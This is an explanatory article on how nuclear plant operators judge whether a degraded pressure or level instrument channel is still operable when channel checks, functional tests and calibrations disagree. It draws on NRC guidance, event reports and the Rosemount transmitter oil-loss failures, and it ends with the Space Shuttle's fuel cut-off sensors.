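# Judging whether a degraded sensor or monitor channel is still trustworthy when checks conflict

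## Monitor channels, how they degrade and how they are checked

A monitor channel is everything between a quantity someone wants to monitor and the resulting reading, alarm or automatic action. A pressure channel in a power station includes the tube that carries the pressure to a sensor, the sensor, the electronics that process its signal, and the display or switch. Any of these parts can deteriorate, so operators check their channels, usually in more than one way, and the checks sometimes disagree. The channel is then considered degraded. It may work less well than before, or operators may just be less sure that it works, but nobody knows that it has failed, and someone still has to decide whether to rely on it. Nuclear plants and airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, and developers who use AI to monitor other AI systems now face a similar one.

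Suppose a pressurised water reactor has four channels measuring the pressure in its pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the cooling water from boiling. Three read close to 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi). The fourth reads 2,290, a larger difference than the instruments' known uncertainties can explain. Yet the fourth channel responded correctly when a technician fed a test signal into it two weeks ago, so the test result conflicts with the comparison between channels. The reactor is at full power, and the operator must decide now whether the plant still has four working pressure channels or only three.

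### From the pipe to the trip

The chain begins at the process connection, where a thin tube called the sensing line carries pressure from the vessel to the instrument. In the instrument, the pressure moves a diaphragm, and a sensor converts the movement into an electrical quantity. The transmitter, often built as one unit with the sensor, sends this quantity on as a signal. Process electronics filter and scale the signal and distribute it to an indicator on the control board, the plant computer, the system that regulates the pressure, and a bistable, which is a switch that changes state when the signal crosses a fixed value called the setpoint.

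The next step depends on the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* explains the reasoning behind the technical rules for the two units at McGuire. Logic cabinets there collect the bistable outputs from all the channels. If enough outputs have changed state, the logic removes the voltage holding the reactor trip breakers closed. The breakers open, the control rod drives lose power, and the rods fall into the core by gravity. This rapid shutdown is called a reactor trip.

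Engineers have had to define where a channel ends and shared equipment begins. In 1986 an NRC regional office asked headquarters how much of the chain a channel test had to cover. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Section 1.0 Definitions* (1986) answered using an industry standard under which a channel "loses its identity where single-action signals are combined." A trip channel therefore runs from the sensor to the point where the logic combines its signal with others, and a test has to cover every relay and contact in between. For a reading that a person acts on, the channel ends at the display.

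### How channels go wrong

Let *x* be the true pressure and *y* the reading. In a healthy channel, *y* equals *x* apart from a little random noise. Common faults change that relation in different ways, and many are hard to detect while the pressure stays near its normal value.

| Fault | Reading (noise left out) | Appearance at steady normal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | *y* = *x* + *b* | A constant offset |
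| Drift | *y* = *x* + *b*(*t*) | An offset that grows over weeks or months |
| Span error | *y* = *a* · *x*, with *a* not equal to 1 | An offset that changes when the pressure does |
| Sticking | *y* = *c* | Normal, if *c* is near the usual pressure |
| Saturation | *y* = *x* up to a limit, then constant | Normal, if the limit lies above the usual pressure |
| Slow response | *y* follows *x* late | Normal |
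| Total loss | *y* has no relation to *x* | Usually zero, full scale or pure noise |

A reactor at full power holds its pressure almost constant for months, and a stuck or sluggish channel looks healthy under those conditions. For example, chemicals and debris can build up inside a sensing line. According to Power Magazine, a partial blockage slows the response without normally affecting the steady output. Only a complete blockage cuts off the pressure information altogether. In the simplest kind of lag, the reading approaches the true pressure at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. If the lag has a time constant of τ seconds and the pressure climbs at *r* psi per second, the reading settles at *r*τ psi below the true pressure. With a time constant of 4 seconds and a climb of 10 psi per second, the channel reads 40 psi low and its bistable changes state 4 seconds late. The accident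 analyses for McGuire assume a maximum time between the pressure crossing the setpoint at the sensor and the rods being fully in, so a channel that is accurate at steady pressure can still be too slow to meet that limit.

Some failures are obvious when they happen, and engineers call these revealed. Many industrial transmitters send their measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so a broken wire produces zero current, which no valid measurement can produce. The trip breakers at McGuire also reveal a loss of power, because they need a voltage to stay closed. Losing it shuts the reactor down instead of silently disabling the protection. A hidden failure leaves everything looking normal until someone runs a check that can find it, or until the plant needs the channel and it does not respond.

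Rosemount pressure transmitters used in nuclear plants contained a sealed sensing module filled with oil. In some of them, a glass-to-metal seal failed and the oil leaked out very slowly. As it leaked, the transmitter's zero point and span could drift and its response could slow. The NRC's *Loss of Fill-oil in Transmitters Manufactured by Rosemount* (1992) explains that the agency was concerned because a transmitter could fail this way in service without anyone noticing, and because the fault could affect several transmitters at once. Rosemount had confirmed about 90 such failures by March 1990 and about 50 more by the end of 1992. High operating pressure was the strongest predictor. The NRC asked plants to replace trip-system transmitters of the affected models that operated above 1,500 psi, a range that includes the pressurizer, or, in most cases, to monitor them monthly for signs of oil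 loss. It also warned that the ordinary calibration interval might be too long to catch the leak. US rules require that operators can readily detect failures in a protection system, and the agency had concluded that its earlier requests to plants were not enough to meet that requirement.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the fourth channel really does read 55 psi too high, and the high-pressure trip has a setpoint of 2,385 psi, the channel will call for a trip when the true pressure is only 2,330 psi. Tripping early is an error in the safe direction, and the worst it can do is contribute to an unnecessary shutdown. But at McGuire the same sensors also feed a low-pressure trip, which protects the fuel from overheating when falling pressure lets the coolant boil too vigorously at the fuel's surface. With that setpoint at 1,945 psi, the channel will respond late, when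 the true pressure has already dropped to 1,890 psi. Whether the channel is "conservative" therefore depends on which trip is meant.

McGuire's engineers place setpoints far enough from the limits in the safety analysis to allow for calibration tolerances, expected drift, signal delays and, for channels that must work in harsh conditions, the effects of the accident environment. A deviation within those allowances does not invalidate the analysis. The operator is concerned about the reading of 2,290 because it appears to fall outside them.

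### The three standard checks

US plants rely on three routine checks, which the NRC defines in its *Standard Technical Specifications*, the model rules for Westinghouse reactors.

A channel check is a "qualitative assessment, by observation, of channel behavior during operation." Where possible, the operator compares the reading with those from independent channels that measure the same quantity. Plant staff set an agreement criterion, which is the largest difference between two readings that known uncertainties can explain, including the difficulty of reading the indicator. The NRC expects this check to find gross failures, but a large difference does not prove a fault. Neutron detectors used at very low power can disagree because one is closer to a neutron source in the core, even though each reading is correct for its detector's location.

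A functional test, known in the rules for Westinghouse plants as a channel operational test, sends a simulated or actual signal into the channel "as close to the sensor as practicable" and confirms that the alarms and trips respond at the right values. Technicians at McGuire take the channel out of service and inject the signal in place of the one from the field instrument. Their test covers only the electronics from that point onward, not the transmitter, the sensing line or the connection to the vessel.

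Calibration compares the channel's output with known values of the measured quantity and adjusts the output if necessary. It has to cover every device the channel needs, including the sensor, with some practical exceptions. For some temperature sensors, the rules allow a qualitative assessment of the sensor in place, followed by normal calibration of the adjustable parts. Technicians cannot easily expose a neutron detector to a known flux, so McGuire adjusts its power-range detectors to match the reactor power calculated from the plant's heat balance.

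The checks also differ in how recent their results are. For steam generator pressure, one plant's schedule in the NRC's *Minimum Frequencies for Checks, Calibrations and Test of Instrument Channels* calls for a channel check every shift, a test every month and a calibration once per refueling cycle, which is commonly every year and a half to two years. Calibration, the check that covers the sensor itself, therefore usually provides the oldest evidence the operator has. Even a flawless calibration from fourteen months ago may be little help in detecting a seal that has begun to leak since then.

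### Redundancy and voting

Plants install several channels for the same quantity so that one failure neither blocks a necessary trip nor causes a needless one. In a two-out-of-three voting arrangement, the reactor trips when any two channels signal a trip. If one channel fails without signaling a trip, both remaining channels must signal one for the reactor to trip, but if it fails while signaling a trip, either remaining channel is enough.

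McGuire generally uses a fourth channel where the same signal also drives a control system. For example, suppose the pressurizer's pressure control system takes its input from a channel that reads too high. The control system will lower the real pressure, perhaps far enough to require a low-pressure trip. The faulty channel has then contributed to the emergency, and because it reads high, it will vote for the trip late or not at all. If one more channel fails, a four-channel system still has the two good votes needed to trip the reactor, while a three-channel system has only one.

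Assume that each channel independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond when needed. Two-out-of-four voting then fails only if at least three channels fail together, which happens about 4 times in a million. If one channel is already dead and nobody knows it, two of the other three must vote to trip, and the chance of a missed trip rises to about 3 in 10,000, some 75 times higher. If a single cause can disable several channels, as oil loss could, their failures are not independent and these figures are far too optimistic.

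An operator who stops trusting a channel can place it in the tripped condition, so that it permanently counts as a vote for shutdown. Any one of the remaining three can then trip the reactor. On the same assumptions, the chance of a missed trip falls to 1 in a million, but a needless shutdown becomes more likely. If each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false trip signal over some period, the chance of a needless shutdown in that period rises from about 6 in 10,000 with four healthy channels to about 3 in 100 with one tripped.

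Under the rules at McGuire, the crew has 72 hours to place a pressurizer pressure channel in trip if it is inoperable, meaning that it cannot perform its specified safety function. If they do not, they have another 6 hours to bring the reactor to a condition that does not require that trip. The clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant no longer meets the requirement, so when the evidence conflicts, the start time depends on that operator's judgement.

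Whether a degraded channel is still trustworthy when checks conflict depends partly on which check gives evidence about the function that matters. If the concern is the low-pressure trip, a passed functional test shows that the electronics would call for a trip if they received the right signal, but not that the transmitter would send it. Comparing the channel with the others does check the transmitter, but only at the current pressure.

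A fault can itself make a check pass. If the three channels that agree near 2,235 psi have transmitters of the same make and age, all slowly losing oil and drifting downward at a similar rate, they would still agree with one another. The fourth channel would look wrong because it disagrees with them, but it would be the only one reading correctly.

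## How nuclear operators decide whether a degraded channel is operable

When a US nuclear plant's rules require a channel to work, one licensed person on the shift must declare it either operable or inoperable. For example, if three pressurizer pressure channels read near 2,235 psi and a fourth reads 2,290, the crew cannot log the fourth as doubtful and carry on. The main guidance on this decision is the NRC's Inspection Manual Chapter 0326, *Operability Determinations* (2019).

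The agency wrote the chapter for its inspectors, who review the decisions of licensees, the companies that hold the operating licences. The binding rules are in each plant's technical specifications, the part of the licence that lists the equipment the plant needs, the tests that equipment must pass, and the actions the crew must take when it is inoperable. As the NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains, a licensee that does not meet one of these minimum conditions must shut the reactor down or follow the permitted remedial actions until it meets the condition. The 2019 edition of the chapter was still current in April 2026, when the NRC (2026) updated the manual's table of contents.

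### Presumption and assurance

Plants initially presume that their equipment is operable. Once a senior operator has declared a channel operable, the crew may assume it stays operable unless they learn otherwise. A reactor would be hard to run without some such rule, because direct tests of a channel are weeks or months apart. Between tests, crews look for contrary evidence on their rounds and in log readings and alarms.

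Under the 2019 text, the crew can keep presuming that the equipment is operable unless a condition has a "substantive" effect on its safety function. The NRC says "substantive" means non-trivial. The effect may occur during the mission time, which is how long the equipment has to keep working, or in the accident that the equipment is there to handle. An error that makes a trip come later than the accident analysis assumes would qualify, but a cracked cover on a control-board indicator probably would not.

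Losing the presumption of operability does not in itself make a channel inoperable, but the licensee can no longer rely on the last declaration and must supply a further basis for continuing to use the channel. The standard for this operability determination is "reasonable assurance" that the channel can perform its specified safety function. The NRC requires a high degree of confidence rather than certainty, and sets no percentage for it. A channel can meet the standard even if its chance of failure has risen. The evidence can be an analysis, a full or partial test, operating experience, engineering judgement or a mixture of these.

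The NRC allows no indeterminate state between operable and inoperable. A crew must therefore decide while the evidence is still incomplete, and cannot use a channel for protection while treating it as suspect on paper. The crew can call a channel operable either because nothing has displaced the presumption that it is operable, or because someone has examined the problem and found reasonable assurance that it is.

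Whoever makes the determination has to assume that the accident happens and judge whether the channel would call for a trip if the pressure fell, however unlikely that is this week. The NRC's *GL 91-18 Assistance Navigator Guidance*, a draft aid to an older version of the rules, gives the example of a damaged seismic restraint. The licensee has scheduled a replacement in two weeks and calculates that an earthquake before then is extremely improbable. Under the draft, this is not a reason to call the equipment operable. The 2019 text keeps this rule but lets licensees use risk estimates to decide how urgently to act.

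A licensed senior reactor operator on the shift decides whether the channel is operable. Engineers may write the analysis, but the operator approves it. An NRC inspector who disagrees has to present credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the licensee considered. The 2019 text gives the example of a diesel generator with a hot bearing, where the senior operator has decided that the temperature does not matter. The inspector could challenge that decision after finding a rising trend that nobody had noticed or a limit in the manufacturer's manual, but not because of a general worry about hot bearings.

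### When the evidence conflicts

A failed test counts for more than a passed one. If a channel fails a surveillance (a test or inspection that the technical specifications require), the crew must declare it inoperable without a further determination. A passed surveillance supports reasonable assurance, but other evidence can outweigh it. The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), an earlier edition of the chapter, described a diesel generator that passes its monthly test while vibration readings suggest a bearing will not last. The test takes a few hours, but the generator may have to run for 30 days after an accident, so it could pass several more tests and still be unable to run that long.

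A plant cannot keep repeating a failed test until it passes. Technicians have to find and correct the cause before they continue. Suppose an intermittent fault lets a bad channel pass one test in three. The chance of getting at least one pass is 70 percent within three attempts and 87 percent within five, even though the fault remains. Repetition can also change the equipment. Working a sticky switch several times may free it, so the last result no longer shows how the switch would have behaved in an emergency. The NRC warns that repeated testing may count as preconditioning, its term for altering equipment in ways that improve a test result.

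Sometimes the measuring equipment used in a test may be at fault. Under the 2019 text, crews testing pumps and valves must attribute any strange result without a clear cause to the pump or valve. Technicians may recalibrate their instruments and repeat the test only after the crew has declared the component inoperable, though they may stop the test to fix an instrument that is obviously malfunctioning. The NRC did not write this rule for pressure channels, but a crew that applied the same order to one would declare it inoperable before investigating the other instruments.

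Whenever new information negates the basis for a crew's finding that a channel is operable, the licensee should declare the channel inoperable. This information may come from outside the plant. US rules require suppliers to report certain defects in nuclear components, and if such a notice names a plant that has installed the defective part, that plant may no longer be able to presume the affected channel is operable.

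A report of a failure at another plant is harder to use as evidence. Under the 2019 text, a licensee may look for indirect signs of the same failure and treat their absence as evidence that the equipment is operable. If the failure would produce no visible signs, the licensee can compare features such as running time and maintenance history with those of other units. An absence of symptoms would have been weak evidence that a Rosemount transmitter was sound, because these transmitters could lose oil unnoticed, and their operating pressure was a better guide.

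At Zion 2, a reactor in Illinois, a comparison between channels conflicted with a technician's test. The channel measured the water level in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. The reactor has to trip if that level falls too far, so a reading that is too high can delay the trip. On 24 July 1979 the crew found this channel reading higher than its companions, but technicians then checked it and found it within tolerance, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1979) for that day. Thirteen days later it read more than 4 percent above the others, against a limit of 2 percent per channel, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1979) for 6 August. In a February 1980 report to the NRC, the plant attributed an out-of-tolerance reading on the same channel to transmitter drift caused by natural ageing. Technicians recalibrated the transmitter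 and returned it to service.

The July test passed, but it left the disagreement unexplained. A crew in that position still has to ask whether the test covered the faulty part, whether the fault comes and goes, or whether the other channels are wrong. This sequence does not prove that the test missed a fault, or that the crew was wrong to rely on the channel in the meantime.

### Compensatory measures

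A licensee can sometimes keep degraded equipment operable, or make it operable again, by adding temporary safeguards, which the NRC calls compensatory measures. These can support the equipment's performance, restore a lost function, or provide extra monitoring so that the crew acts before the equipment becomes inoperable. The NRC wants them to be simple, place little burden on the operators, and end when the licensee has fixed the underlying problem.

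The NRC's draft aid to the older rules gives the example of an air-operated safety valve with a slow leak in its air supply. A quick calculation shows enough air left for the valve to work. Under the draft, the calculation alone is not enough, because the leak could grow. It might be enough when combined with measures to ensure that the leak does not worsen and a plan to repair it.

Operators have fewer options for a reactor trip channel. The NRC does not let them make the channel operable by stationing someone at the control board to trip the reactor by hand if the pressure falls, because manual action cannot replace automatic protection of a safety limit. The operator may still act to make the plant safe, and probably should, but the channel stays inoperable.

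The licensee could also shift the channel's setpoint to cancel its error, but must review this as a temporary change to the plant, including any side effects. A fixed shift also corrects drift poorly. If the error grows by 5 psi a week, a correction that was exact on the first day is off by 30 psi after six weeks.

Under the 2015 text, the NRC expected plants to repair equipment sooner if it was operable only because of a compensatory measure, since the need for one suggested more serious degradation. The NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since July, calls for inspectors to confirm that the measures are in place, work as intended and do not interfere with the safety function.

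### What changed between 2015 and 2019

The 2019 text replaced the 2015 phrase "reasonable expectation" with "reasonable assurance". Both editions require a high degree of confidence but not certainty, though the new phrase sounds stricter. The 2019 text notes that licensees may keep using the old one. Other changes probably matter more to a crew with a doubtful channel.

| Point | 2015 text | 2019 text |
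|---|---|---|
| What starts a determination | A degraded, nonconforming or unanalysed condition that puts operability in question | A substantive functional impact that ends the presumption |
| Timing | An immediate determination, with a prompt follow-up where needed, often within 24 hours | Assessment without undue delay, with no separate stages |
| Missing information | Inoperable, if nobody can reasonably expect the missing facts to support operability | Collect what is missing, then decide promptly |
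| Equipment that works now but is no longer reliable | Inoperable | No matching sentence in the definitions |

Under the older text, a degraded condition that raised a question about operability led straight to a determination. Under the newer text, the senior operator first decides whether the effect is substantive, and a determination follows only if it is. This removes work on trivial defects, but it also moves part of the judgement to an earlier, less formal step.

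The two editions also treat missing evidence differently. In 2015 the NRC told licensees to declare equipment inoperable if they could not conclude from the available information that it was operable. The 2019 edition omits that sentence. It still requires enough information for reasonable assurance of operability once a determination has begun, but until then equipment is presumed operable unless there is sufficient evidence that it isn't.

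### One drifting channel out of four

Suppose the fourth pressurizer channel's reading has been rising by 5 psi a week relative to the others. The setpoint and time limits below are McGuire's, and the other figures are illustrative. Plant staff have set the agreement criterion at 40 psi, which allows for errors in both channels being compared. The low-pressure trip is set at 1,945 psi, and the accident analysis assumes that each working channel signals a trip before the true pressure falls below 1,915 psi. A channel that reads more than 30 psi too high would therefore signal a trip too late.

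After five weeks the fourth channel reads 2,260 psi, which is 25 psi above the others. It passes the channel check and would still trip in time, so there is no substantive impact yet. The 2015 text would still have called for an evaluation if the trend suggested that the channel would fail its acceptance criteria before the next test. That advice suits a trip channel less well than a diesel generator, because the generator has to run for 30 days, while the channel has to act only once, within seconds. A drift of 5 psi a week hardly matters over a few seconds, but the sensor's next full calibration may be a year away, and by then the error will be far too large.

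At this point the crew can add a compensatory measure. They log the difference every shift so that the trend shows the problem before the channel fails its check, and the senior operator decides in advance to declare the channel inoperable if the difference reaches 30 psi. Without this measure, the channel would keep passing its check between the sixth and eighth weeks, when the error is more than 30 psi but less than 40, even though its low-pressure trip would come too late.

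Suppose nobody follows the trend. At 8:00 on a Monday in the eleventh week, the operator finds the channel reading 2,290 psi, 55 psi above the others. If the plant's procedure makes 40 psi the acceptance limit for the required check, the check has failed and the channel is inoperable. If the procedure treats 40 psi only as a prompt to investigate, the senior operator has to consider the effect on the safety function. Assuming the other three readings are correct, the channel would not signal a low-pressure trip until the true pressure had fallen to 1,890 psi, which is 25 psi too low, so the channel can no longer be presumed operable.

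Unless someone finds evidence that the other three channels are wrong, the licensee has no basis for reasonable assurance that the fourth is operable. The functional test two weeks ago does not help, because it started downstream of the transmitter and so did not check it. The channel would trip early on high pressure, but it must also trip on low pressure. Having an operator ready to trip the reactor manually does not make the channel operable.

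At 9:00 the senior operator declares the channel inoperable. The crew now has 72 hours, until 9:00 on Thursday, to place it in trip, and a further 6 hours, until 15:00 that day, to bring the reactor to a condition that does not need this trip. They have little reason to wait, because the channel's false reading stops affecting the vote as soon as they place it in trip.

The crew at Salem 2 in New Jersey faced almost the same situation on 6 June 1981. During a routine channel check at 17:00, pressurizer pressure channel 1 read above the maximum allowed tolerance. According to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1981), the crew declared the channel inoperable and tripped its bistables.

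Crews at the same unit also declared steam generator level channels inoperable over discrepancies of very different sizes. The NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1982) for 19 February describes a channel that read 20 percent above two others, while the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1982) for 23 November describes another that read only 4 percent above the rest. The November fault triggered two required actions at once because the channel served both the reactor trip system and the system that starts emergency equipment.

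While the channel is in trip, the licensee has to determine how far the problem extends. At Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, operators noticed in January 1981 that one of four safety channels for steam generator level was reading about 10 inches high. The plant reported to the NRC (1981) that the fault also affected a channel used to control the level, because the two transmitters shared connections to the steam generator. The plant removed the second transmitter from the control circuit.

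At the plant in the example, technicians now apply known pressures to the transmitter and confirm the 55 psi error. If ordinary ageing explains the error, they can recalibrate the transmitter and verify that the channel works. If the transmitter is losing oil, the error will return after recalibration, so they have to replace the transmitter. Once they have corrected the cause and restored the channel, the senior operator can declare it operable, and it is again presumed to be operable from then on.

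Plants can exceed these time limits. The Day's *NRC finds two new problems at Millstone* (2013) reported that a probe measuring the level of fission in a reactor at the Connecticut plant had been out of service for 31 days, although the licence allowed only seven. The NRC gave this its lowest grade of safety significance.

### Does the presumption favour continued operation?

The licensee earns money by running the reactor, and its own employee decides whether a problem is serious enough to end the presumption that the channel is operable. An inspector who disagrees has to produce new evidence. The NRC also accepts that a licensee might not formally document why it judged the effect on a safety function to be insignificant. A poor decision at this first step can therefore leave less to review than a poor operability determination would.

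Inspections reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Under the 2026 procedure, inspectors at most single-reactor sites review at least 13 determinations or similar assessments a year. The NRC also suggests they check shift logs, records of urgent repairs and lists of postponed modifications for conditions that should have led to a determination but did not. They still see only a sample, and a condition appears in the logs only if someone noticed it and wrote it down.

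Defenders of the presumption can reply that taking equipment out of service carries its own risks. Each precautionary shutdown would put the plant through changes in power, pressure and temperature. The NRC recognises this, and lets a licensee ask it to temporarily refrain from enforcing a requirement when strict compliance would cause a shutdown or a disturbance with no corresponding safety benefit. Some tests also disable a channel, which makes it inoperable until technicians restore it. The agency accepts this because most tests are short and the assurance they provide outweighs the temporary loss of the channel.

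This reply justifies giving crews time to act, but it is a weaker reason for calling a doubtful channel operable. When one channel out of four is faulty, the crew can place it in trip and keep running instead of either trusting it or shutting down. The main drawback is a higher chance of a needless trip. The NRC can allow for such drawbacks when it approves a completion time or agrees not to enforce a rule, but it excludes them from the judgment of whether the channel would work.

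The reply is stronger when the doubt covers several channels. McGuire's 72-hour allowance applies to a single inoperable channel, so a suspected defect in all four transmitters could force a reactor shutdown on thin evidence. But a mistaken presumption of operability is also most dangerous in this case, because the remaining channels may have the same defect. Comparing each transmitter's age, service pressure and maintenance history can at least help the licensee decide which ones to test first.

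Event reports give only limited reassurance that crews rarely misjudge a channel, because a channel that stays in service with an undetected fault produces no report. The Salem reports exist because operators noticed a difference and acted on it. Plants can also be slow to report conditions they know about. In late 2020, inspectors found that Susquehanna, a plant in Pennsylvania, had failed to report within 60 days that it had exceeded 26 percent power with two reactor protection channels inoperable, according to an NRC inspection report.

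A hidden fault can last much longer than a declared one, which makes it worse. Once the crew at McGuire declares a channel inoperable, it can remain untripped for 72 hours. If its transmitter fails just after a calibration and nothing reveals the fault until the next one, 18 months later, the plant relies on a failed channel for about 180 times as long. Operators presume that a channel is operable until contrary information appears, so the presumption protects the plant only as well as the checks that could supply that information.

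## What each kind of check can and cannot detect

Two checks contradict each other only if they examine the same part of a channel, under the same conditions, at about the same time. In the pressurizer example, the functional test left out the transmitter and the later comparison included it, so if the transmitter has drifted, both results are correct. The functional test also makes the electronics a less likely source of the 55 psi difference, although they could have failed in the two weeks since that test.

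Many conflicts disappear in this way once the crew has listed which parts each check exercised, at what pressure and temperature, and when.

### Five checks compared

Radiation Incorporated's *Study of Techniques for Redundancy Verification without Disrupting Systems* (1970), written for NASA, sorted methods of checking duplicated equipment by whether they compare an output with another output, a reference or the equipment's own input. A channel check compares outputs without disturbing the channel, but it tests the channel only at the plant's current pressure. In a functional test or a calibration, the technician controls the input and can test the channel at values that the plant is not producing.

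| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Channel check | A large offset from the other channels at the present pressure | Small offsets, slow response, errors at other pressures, a reading stuck near its normal value, a faulty bistable |
| Functional test (injected signal) | Faults from the injection point onward, such as a shifted setpoint or a dead relay | Anything upstream, usually the sensor and sensing line |
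| Full calibration | Zero and span errors, sticking and saturation at the values tested | Slow response, blockages upstream of the point where the test pressure enters, faults that begin later |
| Response-time test | A sluggish sensor, and a partly blocked sensing line if the method includes the line | A constant offset or slow drift |
| Online monitoring | Drift at the operating pressure, often while it is still small | Errors at other pressures, a failed sensor whose output looks normal, a faulty bistable |

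A sluggish transmitter can pass a calibration because technicians usually let the reading settle before they record it. A transmitter with a time constant of 4 seconds registers more than 99 percent of a step change in pressure within 20 seconds. A response-time test measures the delay, for example by applying a steadily rising pressure and comparing the transmitter's output with that of a fast reference sensor.

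*Performance Monitoring for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrument Channels in Nuclear Power Plants* (2002), a US industry standard from ISA, reports that research found few mechanisms that could slow certain pressure sensors, so plants reduced periodic response-time tests for them. Resistance thermometers still needed the tests. Reducing the tests is justified only to the extent that the research identified the relevant failure mechanisms.

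Online monitoring is in effect an automated channel check. A computer collects readings from the redundant channels, estimates the true value and tracks how far each channel departs from the estimate. The simplest estimate is the average, but a drifting channel pulls the average towards itself. Davis (1998), in *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance*, made the case for using this method to lengthen the interval between calibrations, with evaluations at least quarterly. The computer takes its signal from a branch of the circuit that does not pass through the bistable, so a functional test is still needed to show that the bistable would switch. Together, the two checks cover most of the chain at normal pressure.

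### Coverage

A check's coverage is the share of a channel's possible failures that it would reveal, weighted by how often each one happens. A test that checks nine of the channel's ten parts can still have low coverage if the tenth part causes most of the failures. If λ is the rate of all hidden failures and λ<sub>d</sub> is the rate of those the check would reveal, coverage is *C* = λ<sub>d</sub>/λ.

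Suppose first that a test every *T* years finds every hidden failure. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between tests, so on average it lasts *T*/2 years before someone finds it. The channel is therefore dead for a fraction of about λ*T*/2 of the time. Engineers call this its average unavailability, and it is also the chance that the channel will not respond if the plant needs it at a random moment. Failures that the test cannot reveal last until someone replaces or completely overhauls the channel after *L* years. Adding the two groups gives the usual approximation:

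*U* ≈ *C*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*L*/2

If a channel has a hidden failure rate of 0.02 a year, a yearly test and a ten-year life, its average unavailability with full test coverage is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. With 70 percent coverage, it is 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.037. The 30 percent of failures that the test misses contribute 0.030 of that total, more than four times as much as the 70 percent it detects.

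| Arrangement | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| Yearly test, full coverage | 0.010 |
| Yearly test, 70% coverage | 0.037 |
| Monthly test, 70% coverage | 0.031 |
| Yearly test, 90% coverage | 0.019 |
| Yearly test, 70% coverage, with one complete test after five years | 0.022 |

Running an incomplete test twelve times as often barely helps, because it detects the same failures sooner but still misses the others. A single complete test halfway through the channel's life helps more.

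The formula assumes a constant failure rate, quick repairs and tests that do no damage. It also slightly overstates the result when failures are not rare, but here an exact calculation still gives 0.036. The coverage figure is usually a larger source of error. An analyst estimates it from a list of known failure modes, which omits any mode nobody has thought of. If the test cannot reveal an omitted mode, the estimated coverage is too high and the estimated failure rate too low.

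### Oil loss in Rosemount transmitters

Millstone 3, a reactor in Connecticut, had twelve Rosemount transmitters measuring coolant flow, three in each of its four cooling loops. Low-flow signals from two of the three in any loop would trip the reactor. Five of the twelve transmitters failed during 1986 and 1987. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-42* (1989), operators saw the signals from these transmitters deviate from those of the redundant channels and become less noisy than usual. The plant placed the affected channels in trip and tried unsuccessfully to recalibrate the transmitters. Rosemount's destructive tests then confirmed that they had lost oil.

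Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, the plant's operator, told the NRC in its *Report of Substantial Safety Hazard* (1988) that the transmitters had failed in the unsafe direction. No loop had ever had two failed transmitters at the same time, so the low-flow trip had always been available. Rosemount had called the failures random, even though the serial numbers were close together. Northeast still planned monthly response-time tests for the next operating cycle.

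The drop in noise was a useful clue because a healthy flow or pressure signal fluctuates slightly all the time, and a slow sensor smooths those fluctuations. With the simple lag described earlier, the size of a fluctuation of frequency *f* is multiplied by 1/√(1 + (2π*f*τ)²). If the pressure swings once every ten seconds, a sensor with a time constant of 0.4 seconds passes 97 percent of the swing, but one with a time constant of 4 seconds passes only 37 percent. On a control board, the failing channel may simply look steadier than the others.

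Leaking transmitters also drifted up or down by about a quarter of a percent or more a month. On a pressurizer transmitter that covers 1,700 to 2,500 psi, a quarter of a percent of the range is 2 psi. With the limits used in the earlier example, an upward drift at that rate would delay the low-pressure trip too much after 15 months, but the transmitter would not fail the 40 psi channel check until after 20 months. A calibration every 18 months would come three months after the trip had become too late.

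Functional tests bypass the transmitter, so they could not reveal the oil leak. The NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) contrasted oil loss with electronic faults, which plants routinely found by watching the readings or through periodic tests. Visual inspection could not confirm a leak either, because the module was sealed.

Calibration was more likely to reveal a leaking transmitter, which might respond sluggishly to the test pressure, fail to cover its full range, or show a lasting shift in zero or span. But a technician who corrects a small shift and returns the transmitter to service removes the symptom without finding the cause. The NRC therefore asked plants to review past calibration records, suggesting the last three for each transmitter, and to look for sustained drift, changes in noise and slow responses after plant disturbances. These methods compare a transmitter with its own history,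 which a single pass-or-fail result does not do.

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's *Rosemount Transmitters* (1989) credits channel checks with finding four of the five transmitter failures at Millstone. The company also estimated the added risk if all five had stayed hidden for up to 18 months, instead of the 16 hours it assumed for an ordinary transmitter failure. For two accidents, a broken pump shaft and a seized pump, the estimated chance of the protection system failing when needed rose 64-fold, from about 5 in 100,000 to about 3 in 1,000. The plant's safety analysis relied on no other trip signal for those accidents.

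Averaged over all the disturbances considered in the plant's design, the increase was only 12 percent, and the estimated frequency of core melting rose by about 1 percent. The company concluded that the plant had not been unsafe. That conclusion applies to the whole plant and depends on those two accidents being rare, so it gives little support for relying on the flow channels to protect against a seized pump. In the same letter, the company reported that it knew of no way to detect oil loss in the pressurizer transmitters while the reactor was at power, which is a warning for crews with a doubtful pressurizer channel.

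The failures also did not occur at the constant rate that the coverage formula assumes. The NRC's *Bulletin 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) reported higher failure rates among transmitters with less than 60,000 psi-months of service (operating pressure multiplied by months in use). At 2,235 psi, a transmitter reaches that figure in about 27 months. Frequent checks were therefore most valuable early in a transmitter's life.

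According to the NRC's *Issue 176*, oil-loss failures fell significantly after the 1992 supplement, and the agency closed the issue without new requirements.

### The Space Shuttle's fuel sensors

The Shuttle's main engines normally shut down when the vehicle reached its target speed. A leak or high consumption could empty a propellant tank before then and run the engines dry, with catastrophic results. Four sensors near the bottom of the hydrogen tank guarded against this. *Shuttle Liquid Hydrogen (LH2) Engine Cut-Off (ECO) System Anomaly* (Stirling, 2008) compares them to the low-fuel light in a car. The computers began monitoring the sensors about ten seconds before the planned shutdown and would stop the engines if two of the four signaled "dry".

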